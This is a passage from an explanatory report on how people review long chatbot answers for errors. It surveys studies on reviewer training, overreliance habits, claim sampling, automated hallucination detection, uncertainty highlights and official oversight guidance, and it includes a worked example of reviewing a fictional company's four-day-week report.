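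Eighteen of the 20 participants improved (p = 0.0009), with an effect size usually considered large (Cohen's d = 0.88). Participants without a graduate background in computer science gained 20 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for the others.

This result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because knowing when to avoid a model only improves the final answer if the person has something better to rely on. Suppose that a pattern fits a share s of the questions, that the model is right on m of these and that the person alone is right on h. If the person would otherwise accept the model's answers, following the guideline changes overall accuracy by

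s · (h − m)

At an error ratio of 0.5, the model is still right two thirds of the time. If the pattern fits 30% of the questions, a person who can answer half of those correctly loses 5 points by following the guideline, while one who can answer 85% gains 5.5 points. Participants could therefore learn exactly when the model was unreliable and still give worse answers. Good predictions should be more useful for checking a long answer than in a closed test if the reviewer can look things up, but the study did not test this.

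The improvement in predictions is also less certain than the p-value suggests. Participants judged the same questions twice within about an hour, and the study had no untrained group to show how much they would have improved without training.

The scoring is a bigger problem, because it compared participants' choices with what the guidelines implied. The researchers included five questions that fit none of the guidelines, and "uncertain" seems to have been the only answer scored as correct on these. Accuracy on them rose from 0% to 63%, but participants could not have known before the training that no guideline applied. If these were five of the 20 questions, they would add about 16 points to the average score, nearly the whole improvement. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning when to answer "uncertain".

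The training did help with some subjects that the guidelines mentioned directly. Accuracy on elementary mathematics questions rose from 60% to 92%. On others, participants applied the guidelines too widely:

| Subject | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
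| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

One guideline described the model as good at sociology. Participants may have assumed it was also good at moral scenarios, since they predicted failure on 16 of these questions before the training and on only three afterwards. A reviewer who learns that a chatbot is reliable on one subject could also wrongly trust it on a related one.

Willingness to learn matters too. In a pilot study with six online workers, some gave nonsensical reasons for their choices and others misunderstood the task. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of the six sets of responses, so they decided to recruit people they knew instead.

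### Finding where the machine took over

Older experiments trained people to recognise machine-written text. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, turned this into a game for students on an artificial intelligence course. Players read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. The passage began with human writing, and in most rounds a language model took over at some point. The models were mainly versions of GPT-2, which are much weaker than current models. Players tried to stop at the first machine-written sentence. They earned five points for the right sentence, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing if they stopped too early.

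Players found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They averaged 2.08 points per round, while guessing would have earned 1.31.

Practice helped only one of the two groups of students. This group received a detailed guide to typical machine errors and earned extra credit based on their scores. The correlation between the number of rounds played and the score was 0.42. The other group received basic instructions and a fixed amount of extra credit, and its correlation was −0.06. Because the groups differed in both instructions and credit, the effects of the guide and the incentive cannot be separated. The group that improved also played about three times as many rounds per person. Its overall average was only slightly higher, at 2.13 points compared with 1.97.

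The incentive also led some students to earn points without reading, by always choosing the end of the passage, and the researchers removed 3,694 responses that followed this kind of pattern. A training programme that rewards reviewers for each error they catch would similarly tempt them to flag everything.

Players also gave a reason when they stopped. The most reliable reasons were common-sense errors, irrelevance to the preceding sentences and contradiction of them, which each averaged 2.53 to 2.57 points. Bad grammar was the least reliable, at 1.78. Recipes were easier than stories or news articles, probably because each began with a list of ingredients. A step that adds cream, for example, is suspicious if the list has none. The results are less informative about repetition loops, because the software applied a repetition penalty to the models.

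In about 200 rounds, the researchers tested an extreme topic shift by switching to an unrelated news article instead of machine-written text. They expected this to be very easy to spot, but players averaged only 2.75 points out of five. Some players may have noticed the shift but concluded, correctly, that a person had written the new text. Even so, noticing an abrupt shift evidently did not always lead players to stop.

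### What a few minutes of training can do

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested three short forms of training with online workers. Each worker read five stories, news articles or recipes of just over 100 words and judged whether a person or a model had written each one. Without training, workers were right 49.9% of the time on texts by people and GPT-3, no better than guessing.

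Three more groups of workers, 1,170 people in all, received training before the same task. The first group read instructions to look for repetition and false claims and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. The second practised on three examples and saw the right answer and an explanation for each. The third did the same with pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-3.

The table gives averages over the three kinds of text. A hit is a machine-written text that workers recognised as such, and a false alarm is a human-written text that they attributed to a machine. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published figures, assuming that half of the texts were machine-written.

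| Training | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Answers given as "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 39% | 35% | 52% | 49% |
| Examples | 50% | 39% | 55% | 65% |
| Pairs of texts | 50% | 45% | 53% | 53% |

Telling people which signs to look for made almost no difference. Practising on examples worked best and was the only method with a statistically significant effect on overall accuracy, although the effect was not significant for any one kind of text. Training with pairs produced the same hit rate as practising on examples but a higher false alarm rate, so much of its effect was to make people more suspicious in general.

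The examples also increased confidence more than accuracy. The share of "definitely" answers rose by about 15 points, while accuracy rose by five. This could be harmful in a reviewer, because someone who feels certain a statement is sound has little reason to look it up.

However, the examples did improve what people paid attention to. In a sample of their comments, the share about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%.

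Long experience may improve detection more than a few minutes of practice. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes these users as accurate and robust detectors of machine-written text. It is unclear whether frequent use made them better at detection or they were already more attentive to language.

### Recognising a machine and recognising an error

Recognising machine-written text and finding errors are different skills. Flagging a true sentence written by a model is correct in an authorship test but a false alarm in a review for errors. Every sentence in a chatbot's answer is machine-written, so knowing this doesn't help a reviewer decide which ones are false.

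The most reliable cues from the game should still be useful, because a contradiction, a nonsensical step or an irrelevant passage is a fault no matter who wrote it. These cues would help reviewers notice some kinds of drift, but not an invented detail that appears late in an answer and fits the text around it. Training would have to persuade people to check such details against a source, and neither the game nor the workers' task measured that.

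### A month of judging news with a chatbot

Helping people judge individual statements does not necessarily teach them to judge new ones. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and then judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

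The discussions raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. Participants were judging items that the chatbot had just explained to them, so this did not test their skill. The researchers had also removed six items that the chatbot misclassified, so participants seldom had to resist bad advice.

Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and nearly all of this decline came from participants accepting fake items as real. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before that day's discussions, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot may explain part of the difference. Participants seem to have partly recovered between sessions, so the 15.3-point decline in accuracy should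 not be read as a permanent loss of ability.

The chatbot may not have caused the decline. The study had no comparison group that judged news for a month without the chatbot, and people in such a group might also have become bored or careless. The analysis of change over time adjusted for differences between participants but not between news items, so harder fake items in the last session could also have caused the decline.

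The stronger finding is that a month of explanations produced no measurable improvement in the group's accuracy. Participants did not always realise this. Eighteen of the 67 doubted at first that the chatbot could teach them but expressed confidence in it by the end. Asking people whether a course was useful is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

How the chatbot explained things may matter. When it asked guiding questions, participants tended to do better on fake items later, when they had no help (a correlation of 0.29, p = 0.047). But the researchers looked at about 20 conversational strategies, so one result of this strength could easily appear by chance.

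### Habits worth teaching

Training could also cover how people work with an answer, not only which faults to look for. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what 77 people did on screen as they worked with a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had instructed to include plausible false information. In a summary of a science article, for example, the chatbot wrote that sneezing flushes out cells, while the article referred to particulates. The researchers measured overreliance by how strongly the false information affected each participant's final work.

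Software grouped similar sequences of clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, and the researchers compared groups with high and low overreliance:

| Task | Low overreliance | High overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | Copied and pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text afterwards | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs |
| Summarising an article | Read the task page carefully at the start and later edited specific words | Scrolled quickly and copied long blocks of text |
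| Ranking survival equipment | Read the chatbot's answer and then ranked the items independently | Went back to the chatbot's answer for each item |

These differences suggest that training could teach reviewers to read the source and form a rough idea of the answer before they see the model's version, so that they have something to compare it with. It could also teach them to work through the text sentence by sentence instead of accepting it in large blocks.

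Another habit is to check doubtful claims against an outside source. In the ranking task, some people with high overreliance paused for a long time and then questioned the chatbot about its answer. One participant explained their disagreement to the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". These people had already sensed a problem, so training them to be more suspicious might have achieved little. They needed to check the claim somewhere else. Asking the chatbot was especially unlikely to help here, because it had been instructed to defend the false information.

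None of this proves that the habits prevent errors. Careful people may both read the task first and notice more mistakes, in which case teaching careless people to read first might not help much. Some of the patterns came from very few people, and the pause before questioning the chatbot came from only nine. Participants had 15 minutes per task, so some may have copied large blocks to finish in time. To find out whether the habits work, researchers would have to teach them to some people and not to others.

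### What a fair test would need

A fair trial would randomly assign reviewers to training or to a comparison group. The trained group could review long AI answers with planted errors and then see which ones they missed and what evidence would have exposed them. The comparison group should spend the same time reviewing similar answers without training or feedback, since practice alone may help. Both groups would take a test before and after. The effect of training on the hit rate is then

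(trained after − trained before) − (untrained after − untrained before)

If the trained group improves from 30% to 50% and the untrained group from 30% to 38%, training accounts for 12 of the 20 points.

The test needs texts that participants have not seen. Half of each group could review set A before the training and set B after it, while the other half reviews them in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets is not mistaken for learning. Some planted errors should be of kinds that the training did not cover, because the participants who misjudged moral scenarios showed that people can apply a lesson too widely. Placing errors throughout the texts would also keep participants from learning to check only the ending.

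Some texts should contain no errors, so that researchers can also measure how training affects false alarms. Experts would have to check these texts thoroughly beforehand. If training raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate by 12 points, reviewers may simply be flagging more. The researchers should also record how long reviewers take and whether they correct the errors they find, because a reviewer can recognise a false statement and replace it with another false one.

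Stringham and colleagues tested people directly after the training, as did Clark and colleagues, so neither experiment shows how long an improvement lasts. All participants should return weeks or months later for a retest with new texts and no reminder of the training.

Such a trial would not have to be very large. To distinguish a hit rate of 45% from one of 30%, the formula given earlier requires about 160 judgements of planted errors per group. That assumes independent judgements, but a careful reviewer will tend to catch many errors and a careless one few. If each reviewer sees m errors and the correlation between judgements by the same person is ρ, the number of reviewers needed per group is

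160 · (1 + (m − 1) · ρ) / m

With ten errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the trial would need about 31 people per group, or 62 in total. Researchers should recruit more than that, because some people will not return for the retest. In the month-long news study, 28 of the 105 people recruited dropped out. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 85 people.

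## Reviewing one long answer, step by step

A reviewer rarely has time to check every statement in a long answer, so the order of the checks matters. The example answer below contains 60 checkable claims, six of which are false. The company, the researchers and the journal are all invented.

Marlow Kitchens, a kitchen fitter with 80 employees, tries out a four-day week for six months. The office manager gives a chatbot the trial plan, the attendance and delivery records, and the results of a staff survey. She asks for a report of about 1,500 words telling the directors how the trial affected staff, customers and deliveries, and what it would cost to continue. The answer has 12 paragraphs, including these passages:

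| Paragraph | Extract |
|---|---|
| 2 | Everyone at the company took part in the trial. Deliveries were as punctual as before, which suggests that a four-day week does not slow them down. |
| 6 | Customers noticed little change, because each team always had someone on duty. Since a team member was available every day, service stayed much the same. With cover in place all week, most customers saw no real difference. |
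| 9 | Colleagues swapped days off when someone was ill. Granite worktops need a new coat of sealant every year. |
| 12 | The fall in sick leave agrees with Hallam and Reyes (2021), who reported a 31% drop in the *Journal of Workplace Scheduling*. |

### From the request to the details

The office manager should first reread her request and check that the answer covers each part. She finds sections on staff, customers and deliveries but nothing on cost. Checking all 60 claims would not have revealed the missing section, because those claims come only from the sections that were written.

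Next, she reads the answer quickly and marks repetition and shifts. The three sentences in paragraph 6 make the same point, so she keeps one and marks it for checking. Nothing in the request or the surrounding text explains the sentence about granite, so she deletes it and marks the sentences next to it, although they may well be true.

She then lists every name, number, date, quotation and reference. She checks the company's own details against the attached documents and everything else against an outside record, starting with the details that matter most to the directors' decision. She finds a wrong figure for sick leave and a survey comment with altered wording. A library catalogue has no record of the journal in paragraph 12.

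Even if the journal had existed, she would still have needed to open the article. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) examined errors in AI-written model cards, documents that describe an AI model. In 60% of cases, the text did not accurately reflect the source it cited. Some mismatches arose because the source files contradicted each other, so a reviewer who finds one supporting passage may also need to check the other files.

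The most damaging error, the sentence "Everyone at the company took part in the trial", is still in the text. The trial plan shows that Marlow's delivery drivers stayed on a five-day week, so punctual deliveries are not evidence of the effect of a four-day one. The sentence is easy to accept as background because it comes early, repeats nothing, fits the subject and contains no detail that would put it on the list.

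### Sampling the unmarked claims

Suppose that the marks and the list together flag 15 claims, including three of the six false ones:

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Total | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The office manager flagged 3 of the 6 errors, a hit rate of 50%, and 12 of the 54 correct claims, a false alarm rate of 22%. One in five of her flags was right. If she had instead picked 15 of the 60 claims at random, she would have found 15 × 6/60 = 1.5 errors on average. Her flags found twice as many, but three errors remain among the 45 unflagged claims.

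To look for these, she can check a random sample of the unflagged claims. The sample should come from the whole text, since only about a quarter of the errors in the long summaries described earlier were in the last fifth. If she checks 15 of the 45, she will find one of the three errors on average. The chance that she finds none is

(30 × 29 × 28) / (45 × 44 × 43) ≈ 29%

A clean sample of this size is therefore weak evidence that the rest is sound. She would have to check 28 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three. Even then she might miss the one about the drivers, so a reviewer should check any claim that the recommendation depends on, whether or not it is in the sample.

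The students who checked citations for HalluHard took about five minutes per claim. At that pace, checking the 15 flagged claims and a sample of 15 others would take two and a half hours, and checking all 60 would take five hours. Checking them all is worth the time if a single remaining error could do serious harm.

### Adding a second reviewer

If the first reviewer catches a share h of the errors, and the second catches a share g of those that the first missed, their combined hit rate is

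h + (1 − h) · g

With h and g both at 50%, the combined rate is 75%. But g is the share of the first reviewer's missed errors that the second reviewer catches, which can differ from the second reviewer's overall hit rate. Two people who both look up references and skip background statements will catch the same three errors in the Marlow report and miss the same three. Each has a hit rate of 50%, but g is zero, so the combined rate stays at 50%. If the second reviewer catches exactly the errors that the first missed, the combined rate is 100%.

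The second reviewer should therefore have different knowledge or a different task. A manager who organised the trial would probably notice the claim about the drivers immediately. Giving the second reviewer a clean copy also makes sense, because the first reviewer's marks could draw attention to the same places.

### Repairing the answer or starting again

Some faults justify discarding an answer before anyone checks its details. The clearest are answering a different question, repeating in a loop for much of the text, and switching repeatedly into another language. Checking names and dates in such an answer is mostly wasted effort, because the checks would have to be redone for a new version.

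Isolated errors are worth repairing. The office manager can correct the sick leave figure and the survey comment, and delete the reference. The error about the drivers needs more than a correction, because the conclusion about deliveries depends on it. She should have that section rewritten from the delivery records and the correct list of participants, and request the missing section on cost separately.

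Two errors in a sample of 15 would suggest about six among the 45 unflagged claims, although an estimate from so small a sample is rough. At that rate, it is usually better to discard the whole answer and ask for it again in shorter parts, each with only the documents it needs. Summarising in chunks nearly removed the weak endings in the experiment described earlier. Someone still has to review each new part and compare the parts with each other, since one might include the drivers and another leave them out.

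### Comparing several answers

Software can help find doubtful claims. One method is to compare several answers to the same request, as Spataru and colleagues did with biographies. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that lets users inspect each claim in a long answer alongside supporting or contradicting evidence from other versions of the answer.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, measured how well this kind of comparison predicts errors. They had the open model Qwen3-14B answer each request once and then another 20 times at a temperature of 1.0. A second model split the first answer into claims and compared each one with the 20 other answers. The uncertainty of a claim is

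u = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

The calculation of u excludes answers that do not mention the claim. If eight answers support a date, ten contradict it and two omit it, u is 10/18, or about 0.56.

Five people from outside the project then looked up 2,000 claims. They found that 77.7% of the 291 claims with a u of at least 0.5 were wrong, compared with 8.6% of the other 1,709. Flagging claims at that threshold therefore has a hit rate of about 61% and a false alarm rate of about 4%. If these rates applied to the Marlow report, the method would flag about six claims, and about four of those would be wrong.

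As with the biographies, the method misses a mistake that the model makes every time. It can also flag true claims, and model uncertainty caused 40 of the 45 false alarms the researchers examined. Someone without the software can ask the same question again in a new conversation, but two or three answers will reveal fewer disagreements than 20.

### Detecting invented names during generation

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes for detecting invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. The probes are small classifiers trained to estimate, from the model's internal state, whether each token belongs to an invented item. The simplest version leaves the model unchanged, while a stronger version adds trainable parts to it.

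The first three rows below show their results for long answers from two Llama models, with the threshold set so that 10% of genuine items were wrongly flagged:

| Method | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging text to which the model gave a low probability | 30–36% | 10% |
| Simple probe | 59–65% | 10% |
| Stronger probe | 68–72% | 10% |
| Comparison with 20 other answers | 61% | 4% |

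The last row comes from the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which used a different model and different texts, so it does not show that comparison is better than a probe. The probe figures also depend on labels from Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. In a test with planted errors, this method found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. The probes also target invented items, not false relationships between real ones. In the example, Marlow's employees and its trial are both real, but the answer wrongly states that all the employees took part.

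Most chatbot users cannot see a model's internal state, but a company could run a finished answer through an open model that has a probe. Probes trained on one model worked nearly as well on text from other models, though they did worse on text from larger ones.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended this approach by training a probe to predict the result of their 20-answer comparison without generating the extra answers. Of the 40% of claims that the probe rated most certain, 6.3% were still wrong, compared with 18.6% of all claims. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to detect invented items and to grade the model's attempts to correct or retract them.

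Automatic detection does not necessarily get worse as answers get longer. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger of two detectors scored 61.0 on incorrect answers under 500 tokens and 63.7 on those over 1,000.

### Using another model as a checker

A reviewer can also ask a second model to compare the answer with its source. The share of errors the model catches may vary greatly by type. GPT-5.2, the best model at finding wrong numbers in *LongNovel*, caught only 36% of the errors about time. A model could also be scored as recognising a faulty summary after finding just one of its errors. The office manager should therefore ask the model to judge each claim and quote the passage that supports it, not just to say whether the report is accurate.

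The choice of checker also matters. *SIRIN* (2026) tested how well models mark the exact words that are false, using F1, a score that combines the share of false text found with the share of marked text that is false. Without special training, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 0 out of 100 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 72.4. With special training, Qwen3-4B scored 74.8.

### How people use the highlights

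In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 regular users of language models two long answers each and had them make five checks per answer. For one answer, the display rated the support for every sentence as low, medium or high. For the other, it gave a ranked list of doubtful points, with an explanation and a suggested check for each.

Participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements without an error when they had the sentence ratings, compared with 0.13 when they had the ranked list. They also finished faster with the list, in about 22 minutes instead of 29. They correctly judged 72.5% of the statements they checked with the list and 62.5% with the ratings, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all the statements they checked with the list contained errors, so they apparently failed to recognise some errors even after the software had flagged them.

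Six participants worried that following the list fragmented their reading, and one admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. A reviewer can reduce these risks by reading the answer once before turning on the highlights and checking a sample of the unmarked claims afterwards.

Highlights can also make people less cautious. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered difficult medical questions with help from a model. Highlighting individual words the model was unsure of raised agreement with its answers from 67% to 73%. A diagram with an uncertainty score for each reasoning step reduced the share of questions on which people opened a source link from 56% to 32%. None of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate. An earlier survey, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*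 (2024), found that people preferred highlights on every phrase and trusted the model more with them. The fact that people prefer a display is therefore a poor reason to choose it for reviewers.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance is much less specific than the steps above. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of generative AI risks in 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), NIST advises that generative AI may need additional human review, tracking and documentation, and greater management oversight. For the Marlow report, the directors would learn much more from a list of which claims the office manager checked, what she checked them against and which ones she left unchecked than from a note saying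 "Reviewed by a person".

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as some of those used in recruitment, so it would not normally apply to a report like Marlow's. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, explains that developers must design these systems to allow human oversight. According to The Art of Service's summary, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide not to use it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028.

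The trial with trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. A second person who only countersigns the first person's decision does not meet this requirement.
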